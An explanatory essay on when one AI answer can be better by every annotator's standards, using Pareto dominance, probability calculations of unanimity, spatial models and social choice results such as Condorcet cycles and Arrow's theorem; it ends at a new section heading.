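# When one AI answer can be better by everyone's standards

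## What it means for one answer to be better for everyone

People who judge the same answers from an AI system often want different things from them. One answer can still be better by everybody's standards, but sometimes every choice disappoints someone. Economists and philosophers have long studied this problem in choices such as tax rates, election candidates and allocations of goods. Their basic tool is *Pareto dominance*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Answer X Pareto-dominates answer Y if nobody judges X worse and at least one person judges it better. How often does one AI answer Pareto-dominate another? How often can people at least accept the same answer, and how much conflict remains however well the answers are written?

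*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" among the requests that split *annotators*, the people whom developers pay or recruit to compare or rate AI answers. One answer discussed style, personal taste and other factors in 356 words. The other took 53 words and amounted to "it depends on the person". The researchers attributed the disagreement to length.

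### Preference, dominance and the frontier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person holds one thing to be better than another. Someone *strictly* prefers X to Y if they find X better, is *indifferent* if they find the two equally good, and *weakly* prefers X if they find it at least as good. Judging an answer "acceptable", by contrast, concerns that answer on its own, so a person can find two answers acceptable and still strictly prefer one.

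Suppose three readers rate four hypothetical answers to the necklace question from 1 to 5. Reader 1 wants reasons, reader 2 wants brevity, and reader 3 likes detail but will accept a short answer.

| Answer | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a vague paragraph | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B: a recommendation with brief reasons | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C: a long buying guide | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| D: one blunt sentence | 2 | 5 | 4 |

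All three readers rate B above A, so B dominates A. This is the strongest form of dominance, *unanimity*, in which every person strictly prefers the same one of the two answers. One answer can also dominate another when some people are indifferent between them. If the readers gave a fifth answer, E, ratings of 5, 4 and 5, E would dominate B because reader 3 would prefer E and readers 1 and 2 would be indifferent.

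Usage varies on this point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat unanimity and Pareto efficiency as the same property, and add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. The "weak Pareto principle" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also concerns strict preference by everyone. It is called "weak" because it requires society to rank x above y only when every person does.

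With E set aside, any move between B, C and D makes at least one reader worse off. Moving from B to C is better for reader 3 but lowers reader 2's score by two points. Moving from B to D is better for reader 2 but lowers reader 1's score by three. Reader 2 prefers D to C, while the other two readers prefer C. No available answer dominates any of these three, and together they form the *Pareto frontier*.

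Dominance therefore cannot pick a winner among B, C and D. That takes a *welfare function*, a formula that turns several people's ratings into one score for the group, and the formulas disagree. Halpern and colleagues contrast a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The mean is 2 in both cases, so a rule that maximises the mean has no reason to choose between them, while a rule that multiplies the utilities favours the even one. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem restricts what any rule can achieve from rankings alone.)

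Dominance also depends on people's judgments, and everyone's judgment can be poor. The standard example in *Social Choice Theory* is two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. No single set of odds could justify both men's preference.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Answer B is better than answer A for everyone. Answer C is not better than A for everyone, because reader 2 gives C a 2 and A a 3.

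*Does any available answer beat a given baseline for everyone?* The answer is yes if the baseline is A, because B is available, and no if the baseline is C. This test is much easier to pass than a comparison between two answers fixed in advance, because any candidate can be the one that beats the baseline. Finding many improvements over a mediocre baseline therefore reflects the quality of the baseline as well as the readers' standards.

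*Is one answer everyone's favourite?* No. Reader 2 likes D best and reader 3 likes C best (reader 1 puts B and C level).

An answer has *universal acceptance* if every reader rates it at or above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 4, everyone accepts B, although readers 2 and 3 each like another answer more. If it is 5, no answer passes. If it is 3, everyone accepts both A and B, so an answer can be acceptable to everyone even when another is better for everyone. An answer on the frontier can also fail to be acceptable to everyone. C is on the frontier, but reader 2 strongly dislikes it.

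Acceptance also depends on the scores readers give, while dominance depends only on how each reader orders the answers. Dominance therefore suits Pareto's original argument that economists had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should only compare better and worse. If reader 2 marked more harshly and took a point off every answer, B would still dominate A, but it would no longer get a 4 from everyone.

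The gap between preferring an answer and accepting it appears in real data. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) examines LMArena votes on requests that need no technical accuracy. LMArena is a public site where users compare the answers of two models. Users had a clear preference in 78.8% of the samples. Two independent annotators reviewed 50 of the samples and judged both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. The check was small, and the annotators were not the voters. Still, a vote for one answer is weak evidence that the voter would have rejected the other.

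### Individuals, groups and averages over prompts

Suppose readers 1 and 2 belong to one political party and reader 3 belongs to another. C averages 3.5 against A's 3 in the first party, and 5 against 3 in the second. C now has *group-average dominance* over A, meaning a higher average rating in each group, but reader 2 still thinks C is the worse answer. A headline such as "both parties preferred it" can be true even when a great many people in both parties prefer something else.

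Such averages hide individual variation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose a favourite among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance traditional, secular or balanced between the two. Preferences in each country clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people in every country clearly leaned towards each combination of values. Participants named only a favourite, so the results don't show which of the other answers they would have tolerated.

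Averaging over prompts (the requests that users type) hides disagreement in another way. Suppose two readers score models M and N on two prompts. Both readers give N a 3 on each prompt. One reader gives M a 5 on the first prompt and a 2 on the second, and the other gives it a 2 and then a 5. Each reader's average is 3.5 for M and 3 for N, so M is better for everyone on average, but its answer doesn't dominate N's on either prompt. Many model evaluations average over people and prompts at once. If M wins 60% of all comparisons, it could be that everyone prefers it on 60% of prompts, that 60% of people prefer it on every prompt, or any mixture of the two.

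### Where the answers and the ratings come from

A language model builds an answer from small pieces of text. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software draws one. The same request can therefore yield a different answer each time, and a developer can collect as many candidates as the budget allows. Annotators then typically either compare answers in pairs or score each one separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied a dataset of each kind. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of answers, may call a tie, and mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' scores stands in for a preference.

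Developers use these judgments to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score *r* predicting how people will judge it. The usual formula for comparisons, as Halpern and colleagues explain, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(an annotator prefers *y* to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. But a 73% win rate can arise in two ways. 73% of people may firmly prefer *y* while 27% firmly prefer *y′*, or everyone may mildly prefer *y* and sometimes click the wrong answer. The score gap is the same in both cases, but *y* dominates only in the second.

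The sampling of candidates matters just as much, because dominance and the frontier depend on which answers are available. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one, and if the model only ever produces secular replies, annotators never get to express the difference. In their tests of 21 models, ordinary sampling produced a set of four answers with at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. (Another language model did the classifying, with 80–91% accuracy on answers that the researchers had already labelled.)

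A wider set of candidates is more likely to include an answer that beats the baseline for everyone, but it also gives each reader more chances of finding a favourite of their own.

### Shared dimensions, contested dimensions and irreducible conflict

Some features of an answer, such as accuracy, are *shared dimensions*, which everyone judging wants to move in the same direction. Others, such as length or political stance, are *contested dimensions*, on which people want different amounts or opposite directions. The simplest way to produce a dominating answer is to improve it on a shared dimension and leave the contested ones alone, for example by correcting a false price in the buying guide without lengthening it. Once the shared dimensions can't be improved any further, every change makes the answer better for some readers and worse for others.

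*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained a small network to find the features on which paired answers differ, then estimated how each feature relates to annotators' choices, holding length constant. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, direct, on-topic answers had a win rate 36 percentage points higher, while answers with paragraphs in place of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower. But the preference about paragraphs also varied more between annotators than any other, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators lean towards prose. A developer who looked only at averages would miss this variation and conclude that everybody wants bullet points.

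The same arithmetic applies to their figures for direct, practical answers, which show a mean effect of 0.39 and a spread between annotators of 0.22. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 4% of annotators prefer less direct answers, so directness is almost a shared dimension. The researchers point out that these are correlations, and they depend on who is judging. Answers with flippant jokes were more likely to be preferred among Reddit users but less likely to be preferred in a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants.

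Rating errors, unclear requests and poor drafts can each account for much of the recorded disagreement on a contested dimension. *Irreducible conflict* is the disagreement over which answer is best that remains after removing them.

Rating errors come first because they affect everything else. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated the same comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but if those rates are roughly typical, two people with identical tastes would disagree in about a third of comparisons through inconsistency alone.

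Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and ask whether some annotators have a preference at all. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers that people give without holding any opinion, from preferences that people assemble on the spot out of whatever seems salient, and from faults of the questionnaire. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency is no guarantee either. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own reading faithfully for years. They disagree about the question, and a clearer question might show that they agree about the answers. (It might also show the reverse.)

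*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which better instructions or corrected mistakes can remove, from signal, which comes from personal beliefs and experience.

People also disagree about which answer is better when a request is unclear. In one example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' data, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request, and one more sentence from the user would probably have settled which answer was better.

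The remaining explanation for conflict is poor drafting. In the example, writing E resolves reader 3's complaint about B but not reader 2's, because reader 2 gives E a 4 and still gives the blunt single sentence a 5. If another draft could earn a 5 from all three readers, the conflict came only from poor drafting. If none could, because no text is both as short as reader 2 wants and as full as reader 1 wants, the conflict is irreducible for any single answer that all three must share. Testing a finite set of candidates cannot prove that no better draft exists, so studies of real answers can at most show that irreducible conflict is likely.

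Evidence on how often each of these situations arises comes from calculation and social choice theory, annotators' ratings, surveys and public votes, the Community Notes system on X, experiments in which models write statements for divided groups, training experiments, and comparisons between shared and tailored answers. Some sources record each person's ranking, while others record only group averages or whether people found an answer acceptable.

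## How often unanimity should be expected, by calculation

If five annotators all prefer the same answer in 20% of comparisons, they agree more than we would expect if their tastes were unrelated, but less than if they shared most of their tastes. To interpret the figure, we need to know what rate each degree of shared taste would produce. We can calculate these rates with probability theory and a little geometry, and most take only a few lines to derive.

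### Two answers and independent tastes

Suppose that *n* people compare answers X and Y, and that each strictly prefers one of them as if by the toss of a fair coin. Whatever the first person prefers, the second agrees with probability 1/2, the third also agrees with probability 1/2, and so on through the remaining *n* − 1 people:

P(all *n* agree) = (1/2)^(*n*−1) = 2^(1−*n*)

Two people agree 50% of the time, three people 25%, five people 6.25% and ten people 0.2%. These figures count agreement on either answer. A developer who wants to know whether everybody prefers a new draft to the old one counts only agreement on the new draft, which is half as likely, or 3.1% for five people.

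Treating each preference as a fair coin flip underestimates agreement, since one answer is often plainly better. If each of *n* people independently prefers X with probability *p*, they all agree with probability *p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.73, so five people would be unanimous 21% of the time. At a *p* of 0.9, they would be unanimous 59% of the time.

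The coin-toss model also excludes ties, which matter a lot when the rating scale is coarse. Suppose five people each give answers X and Y a thumbs up or thumbs down at random. Each person has a 3/4 chance of rating X at least as high as Y, so the chance that all five do is (3/4)^5, or 23.7%. Subtracting the 3.1% of cases in which all five rate the answers equally leaves a 20.6% chance that X dominates Y. Y is equally likely to dominate X, so one answer dominates the other in 41% of comparisons by chance alone. All five people strictly prefer the same answer in only 0.2% of comparisons. A study that uses thumbs and counts "nobody rated it lower" as success will therefore find far more dominance than one that asks people to choose between the answers.

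### Partly shared tastes

People's tastes usually overlap without coinciding. A standard way to represent this is to give each person *i* a *preference gap*, which measures how much better they find X than Y and is negative if they prefer Y. The gap has a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the individual:

gap of person *i* = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

C might reflect X's greater accuracy, and Eᵢ how person *i* feels about X's length. C and every Eᵢ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep every gap's standard deviation at 1 and make ρ the correlation between any two people's gaps. At ρ = 0 this is the coin-toss model, and at ρ = 1 everyone has the same gap.

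Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, quote Sheppard's formula, which gives the probability that two such gaps are both positive as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Both gaps are equally likely to be negative, so two people agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The result for three people follows by counting pairs. Either all three agree, in which case no pair disagrees, or one person stands alone and disagrees with both of the others, which makes two disagreeing pairs. The expected number of disagreeing pairs is therefore twice the probability that the group is split. It is also three times the probability that any given pair disagrees. Setting the two equal gives

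P(all three agree) = 1 − (3/2) · P(a given pair disagrees) = 1/4 + 3 · arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

or about 35%, 50% and 69% when ρ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This agrees with the formula that *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) traces to David (1953). The counting step doesn't need bell curves, or even equal correlations. Whenever three people each strictly prefer one of two answers, and pairs of them agree at an average rate *a*, the three are unanimous in (3*a* − 1)/2 of comparisons. A dataset with three annotators per comparison and no ties therefore contains no information about unanimity beyond its average rate of pairwise agreement.

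For larger groups, the probability of unanimity is easy to calculate when ρ = 0.5, because the shared and private parts then carry equal weight. Every gap is positive exactly when C is larger than all of −E₁, −E₂, …, −Eₙ. C and these *n* quantities are *n* + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is the largest with probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, C is the smallest, and every gap negative, with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of unanimity is therefore 2/(*n* + 1), which is 33% for five people and 2% for a hundred.

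For other values of ρ, the probability of unanimity has to be calculated by computer. If C has the value *c*, people's preferences are independent, and each person prefers X with probability Φ(*c*√(ρ/(1 − ρ))), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The probability that all *n* people prefer X is the average of this probability raised to the power *n*, taken over the distribution of C, an identity that Pinasco and colleagues take from Steck. Doubling the result, to include the case where everyone prefers the other answer, gives the bottom two rows of the table.

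| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 15% | 33% | 58% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.004% | 2% | 22% |

The same identity explains why every column falls towards zero. However good X is, each person still has some chance of a private reason to prefer Y, and with enough people somebody will have one. A larger group is unanimous only when C is more extreme, and extreme values of C are rare. Pinasco and colleagues prove that for large groups the probability shrinks roughly like *n*^(1−1/ρ), or *n*^(−4) at ρ = 0.2 and *n*^(−1/4) at ρ = 0.8. An advantage that everyone tends to recognise doesn't change the exponent. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) studies the equivalent problem of many loans all defaulting, and finds the same leading exponent whatever the probability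 that any single loan defaults. In this model, the probability of unanimity falls towards zero as the group grows unless ρ = 1, where tastes are identical.

In this calculation, agreement disappears in large groups partly because the bell curve puts no upper limit on how strong a private preference can be. If nobody's fondness for brevity could outweigh, say, a dangerous error in a medical answer, a group of any size would unanimously prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. Whether agreement really disappears in large groups therefore depends on how often one answer is so much better that no taste could reverse the choice.

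Rating errors lower the maximum rate of unanimity. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a ρ of about 0.54. If five people had identical tastes but were each this inconsistent, all five would record the same choice in only about 36% of comparisons. The 20% in the opening example would be a little over half of that maximum.

Giving every pair of people the same correlation is also a simplification, and a serious one when people belong to camps, because average agreement is a poor guide to unanimity among more than three people. Suppose a hundred people form two camps of fifty. Members of each camp always agree with each other, and the two camps' preferences are independent. Pairs of people then agree about 75% of the time on average. A single ρ fitted to that rate would be about 0.71 and would predict unanimity in 12% of comparisons, but the hundred are actually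 unanimous in 50%, because that is how often the two camps agree. If the camps always opposed each other, pairs would still agree about half the time on average, but the hundred would never be unanimous.

### Many candidates

A developer can sample 16 answers as easily as two, and only needs one of them to beat the baseline for everyone. To see how much this helps, suppose that *n* people each rank *m* candidates without ties, and that all rankings are equally likely and each person's ranking is independent of the others'. How many candidates will be *undominated*, and therefore on the Pareto frontier?

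With two people, we can list the candidates in person 1's order, best first. Only candidates earlier in the list can dominate a given one, because person 1 prefers it to all the later ones. The candidate in position *i* is therefore undominated exactly when person 2 ranks it best among the first *i*, which has probability 1/*i*. The expected number of undominated candidates among *m* is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 3.4 for 16 candidates.

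To add a third person, line the candidates up in person 1's order again. The one in position *i* is undominated if none of the *i* − 1 ahead of it is better for both person 2 and person 3. This is the two-person problem with *i* candidates, of which 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i* are undominated on average, so each has a probability of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*)/*i*. Summing over the positions gives 6.5 for 16 candidates. Every further person repeats the step, and the general result is

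E(undominated candidates) = the sum of 1/(*i*₁ · *i*₂ · … · *i*ₙ₋₁) over all whole numbers 1 ≤ *i*₁ ≤ *i*₂ ≤ … ≤ *i*ₙ₋₁ ≤ *m*

For five people and 16 candidates it comes to 11.9.

*On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel, 1966) studies the number of undominated points among random vectors, in which each coordinate can stand for one person's score. *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (O'Neill, 1981) poses the same problem for *n* players who bargain over *m* outcomes, with all rankings equally likely. The two versions match because dominance depends only on order, and independent scores from any continuous distribution produce the same random rankings. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the probability that one particular candidate is undominated,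 which is the formula above divided by *m*.

That probability answers the question about baselines. Pick one of the 16 candidates at random as the baseline. With five people it is undominated with probability 11.9/16, or 74%, so at least one of the other 15 dominates it 26% of the time. More candidates help considerably:

| People | Chance that another candidate dominates a random baseline: 16 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
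|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 59% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 26% | 56% | 84% |

Each rival dominates the baseline with probability 1/32, as in the two-answer case, so on average 0.47 of the 15 rivals do. The chance that at least one does is lower, at 26%, because the dominating rivals tend to be concentrated in cases where several people rank the baseline low, and a good baseline has none.

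Finding an answer that everybody likes *best* is far harder. Each candidate is the favourite of all five people with probability (1/16)^5, so with 16 candidates the chance that some answer is everyone's favourite is 1 in 65,536. Finding one that everybody accepts can be very easy. If each person independently accepts 80% of answers, all five accept a given answer only 33% of the time, but at least one of the 16 suits them all 99.8% of the time. With the same people and candidates, the chance of unanimity is therefore 26%, 1 in 65,536 or 99.8%, depending on which of the three outcomes a study measures.

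When people's tastes are independent, the number of candidate answers needed before one is likely to dominate another grows exponentially with the size of the group. There are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of *m* candidates, and in a group of *n* people the first answer in a pair dominates the second with probability 2^(−*n*). For 16 candidates and 20 people, the chance that any answer is dominated is therefore at most 240/2^20, or about 0.02%. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, start from this bound and find a turning point at about 2 · log₂(*m*) people, which is eight people for 16 candidates. As *m* increases, the number of dominated candidates grows without limit in groups below the turning point, and there are almost surely none in groups above it. A hundred people would need about 2^50 candidates, or a million billion, before one answer could be expected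 to dominate another.

Shared tastes make unanimity more likely. At ρ = 0.5, a given rival dominates the baseline for all five people with probability 1/6, so an average of 2.5 of the 15 rivals do, up from 0.47 with independent tastes. *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (Cristi, Kong and Zhang, 2026) proves that in a bell-curve model with any correlations short of perfect dependence, the expected number of undominated candidates grows like (log *m*)^(*n*−1), and correlation changes only the constant factor. This result describes very large sets and is a poor guide to small ones. With independent tastes the constant is 1/(*n* − 1)!, so for five people and 16 candidates the formula gives 2.5 undominated answers, but the exact expected number is 11.9.

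Opposed tastes, by contrast, leave more candidates undominated. When two people have roughly opposite preferences, the typical number of undominated candidates is around the square root of *m*, compared with the logarithm of *m* when their tastes are independent (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009, *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*). If one person's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's, no candidate dominates any other, however many a developer samples.

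Real rankings are not random in this way. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. Some rentals are better than others, which makes agreement easier than under the random model. People also tend to rank similar rentals close together, so someone who likes beaches will put most of the beach houses near the top. AI answers have both properties, and samples from one model may differ so little that 16 candidates offer much less choice than 16 distinct answers would.

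One way to build in such similarity is to treat an answer as a bundle of optional features, such as an example, a caveat or a table. Ten features make 1,024 possible answers. Suppose each reader attaches a random positive or negative value to each feature and judges an answer by the total. Two readers will agree on the sign of half the features on average. An answer that includes a feature both dislike, or omits one both like, is dominated by the same answer with that feature corrected. A random answer avoids this mistake on a given feature with probability 3/4, and on all ten with probability (3/4)^10, or 5.6%. At least 94% of the possible answers are therefore dominated. With five readers, the same calculation gives at least 27%.

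Some conflict remains even here. In *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto-Optima*, Brunsch, Goyal and colleagues (2014) prove a lower bound on the expected number of undominated bundles. The bound is 5 of the 1,024 bundles for two readers and 16 for five.

### Ideal points and distance

The spatial model represents each answer as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as length, formality or political stance. Each reader has an *ideal point*, and likes an answer less the further it lies from that point.

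In the simplest case, two readers disagree only about length. Reader 1 wants 100 words and reader 2 wants 300. A 500-word draft is too long for both, and cutting it to 300 brings it 200 words closer to each reader's ideal. Cutting a 200-word draft makes it worse for reader 2, and lengthening it makes it worse for reader 1. The same is true of every length from 100 to 300 words, so these lengths make up the frontier.

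Improvements by everyone's standards become rarer as a draft approaches that range. Any draft of 100 to 499 words dominates the 500-word draft, but only drafts of 280 to 319 words dominate the 320-word draft. If new drafts had random lengths between 0 and 600 words, two out of three would dominate the 500-word draft, about one in fifteen would dominate the 320-word draft, and none would dominate the 200-word draft.

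With more readers and more dimensions, the frontier is the *convex hull* of the ideal points, the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For two readers it is a line segment, and for three readers whose ideal points don't lie on one line it is a filled triangle.

Every answer *x* outside the hull has a projection *p*, the point of the hull nearest to it. For any reader's ideal point *z*, the angle at *p* between the directions to *x* and to *z* is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from *p* towards *z* would stay in the hull and come closer to *x*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from *x* to *z* is at least the squared distance from *p* to *z* plus the squared distance from *x* to *p*. So *p* is strictly closer than *x* to every ideal point, and all the readers prefer it.

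Now take an answer *x* inside the hull. It is a weighted average of the ideal points, *x* = *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Moving the answer by a step *d* changes reader *i*'s squared distance by |*d*|² + 2*d*·(*x* − *z*ᵢ). If we average these changes with the same weights, the second term averages to zero, because the weighted average of the *z*ᵢ is *x*. The average change is therefore |*d*|², which is positive, so at least one reader ends up further from their ideal. Hence no answer dominates *x*.

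Accuracy adds a dimension on which the readers agree. Suppose both want no errors, and each minds one error as much as 50 words of unwanted length. Their ideal points are now 100 words without errors and 300 words without errors, and the frontier is the line of error-free answers between them. No change to the length alone of a 200-word draft with two errors would please both readers, but correcting the errors would. The corrected answer can also differ somewhat in length, because any error-free answer of 159 to 241 words is better than the draft for both readers.

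To measure how common improvements are, we can calculate the share of small random changes to the draft that would help both readers. A small change helps a reader if its direction is within 90 degrees of the direction to their ideal. If the directions to the two ideals are θ degrees apart, the share of changes that help both is (180 − θ)/360. For a 200-word draft with four errors, this share is 35%. It falls to 25% with two errors, 15% with one, and zero with none.

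This is Sheppard's formula again, with ρ equal to the cosine of θ. When an answer is far from both ideals, they lie in nearly the same direction from it, and the two readers' preferences about any small change are almost perfectly correlated. On the frontier between the ideals, the directions are opposite and the correlation is −1. The ρ that a study estimates therefore depends on the quality of the answers as well as on the annotators. Two readers who look like-minded when they judge bad drafts would look opposed when they judge very good ones.

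The hull of two ideal points is a line segment however many dimensions the space has, and the hull of five has at most four dimensions. Answers differ in dozens of ways, so nearly every real draft lies off the frontier, and some conceivable answer would be better for everyone. The mere existence of a better answer is therefore less impressive, and the gain may be tiny. A draft of 301 words is too long for both readers, but neither is likely to notice the extra word, let alone report it reliably in a rating.

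Using plain distance implies that all readers weigh the dimensions equally, which real readers don't. If reader 1 cares mainly about length and reader 2 mainly about tone, the frontier between their ideal points is usually a curve, and projecting an answer onto the straight line between those points need not make it better for both. The larger problem is that the model lets an answer move anywhere. Suppose a correct answer to a tax question takes at least 250 words, while a 150-word answer must leave out an exception and so has one error. On the scale above, reader 1 prefers the short answer and reader 2 the correct one, so neither answer dominates, even though both readers want the error gone.

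## What social choice theory says about unanimous preference

Neither of the two tax answers dominates the other, so unanimity alone gives a developer no grounds for choosing between them. Social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can be combined into collective ones, is largely about cases like this.

The *Pareto condition* requires a group to rank X above Y whenever X dominates Y, and requires nothing about other pairs. In the necklace example, it ranks only one of the six pairs of answers, B over A. The resulting ranking is a *partial order*, which means it can leave some pairs unranked but never runs in a circle. It can't run in a circle because if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z.

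Unranked pairs aren't ties. If they were, C would be tied with both A and B, so A and B would have to be tied with each other, but everyone prefers B to A.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Majority votes on each pair could fill the gaps, but the Marquis de Condorcet found a problem with this method in 1785. Suppose three readers each care about a different quality, and three drafts, P, Q and R, have these qualities to different degrees.

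| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, who wants brevity | P | Q | R |
| Reader 2, who wants thoroughness | Q | R | P |
| Reader 3, who wants warmth | R | P | Q |

No draft dominates another, because one reader disagrees with the other two about each pair. Readers 1 and 3 prefer P to Q, readers 1 and 2 prefer Q to R, and readers 2 and 3 prefer R to P. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever draft the developer picks, two of the three readers prefer the same alternative.

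If the developer runs a knockout instead, the order of the contests decides the result, because the draft that enters last always wins. If P and Q meet first, P wins and then loses to R, but if Q and R meet first, Q wins and then loses to P.

A dominated draft can even win a knockout. If we add Q′, a copy of Q with a spelling mistake, every reader ranks it just below Q. P knocks out Q, R knocks out P, and Q′ knocks out R, because readers 1 and 2 prefer even the misspelt version to R. Q′ wins, although all three readers consider it worse than Q, which was eliminated in the first round.

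Such cycles are uncommon in small sets. If three people rank three drafts at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one, or 5.6%. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) quotes a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that such cycles are probably not widespread. It also cites simulations of 15 voters with preferences based on distance, as in the spatial model. Some option beat every other by majority 98% of the time with three options, but 59% of the time with 50. Elections rarely have 50 candidates, but a developer can easily sample that many answers.

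Brandl and colleagues favour drawing the winner by lot when majority preferences form a cycle, with odds calculated from the sizes of the majorities. In the example, each draft would have a one-third chance. They concede that voters would hardly accept this for a presidential election, but think it suits frequent, minor choices, such as where coworkers should have lunch. A language model already draws its answers at random, so the method suits a model better than it suits most institutions.

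### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might do better. Kenneth Arrow approached the problem from the other end in 1951, by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and asking which rules meet them. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
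- *Social ordering*: the rule always produces a complete ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.

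Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting fails the second condition because of cycles. The *Borda count*, which gives a draft one point for every draft that a reader ranks below it, avoids cycles but fails the fifth. Suppose three readers rank the drafts P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P. Q wins with 7 points to P's 6 and R's 2. If the last two readers then decide that R is the worst draft, their ranking becomes Q, P, R, and P wins by 8 points to 7. Nobody has changed their mind about P and Q. (In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, standard reward-model training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does.)

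One possible escape is to relax the second condition and let the group treat unranked pairs as ties, even though such ties don't carry over from one pair to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Allan Gibbard's proof that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy. The group strictly prefers X to Y whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers Y. If the group calls every pair a tie unless one draft dominates the other, everyone is an oligarch and a single objection blocks any change.

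The Pareto condition by itself is easy to satisfy, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can extend it to a complete ranking and also meet the other four conditions. Some groups can still have a clear winner. If three readers differ only about length and want 100, 200 and 300 words, a 200-word draft wins a majority vote against any other, because the first two readers prefer it to anything longer and the last two prefer it to anything shorter. Arrow's first condition requires the rule to handle every conceivable disagreement, and real readers may never have the ones that cause trouble.

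The theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so the rules he studied don't depend on how strongly people hold their preferences. Most methods for choosing between frontier answers drop that restriction.

### Weights and comparisons between people

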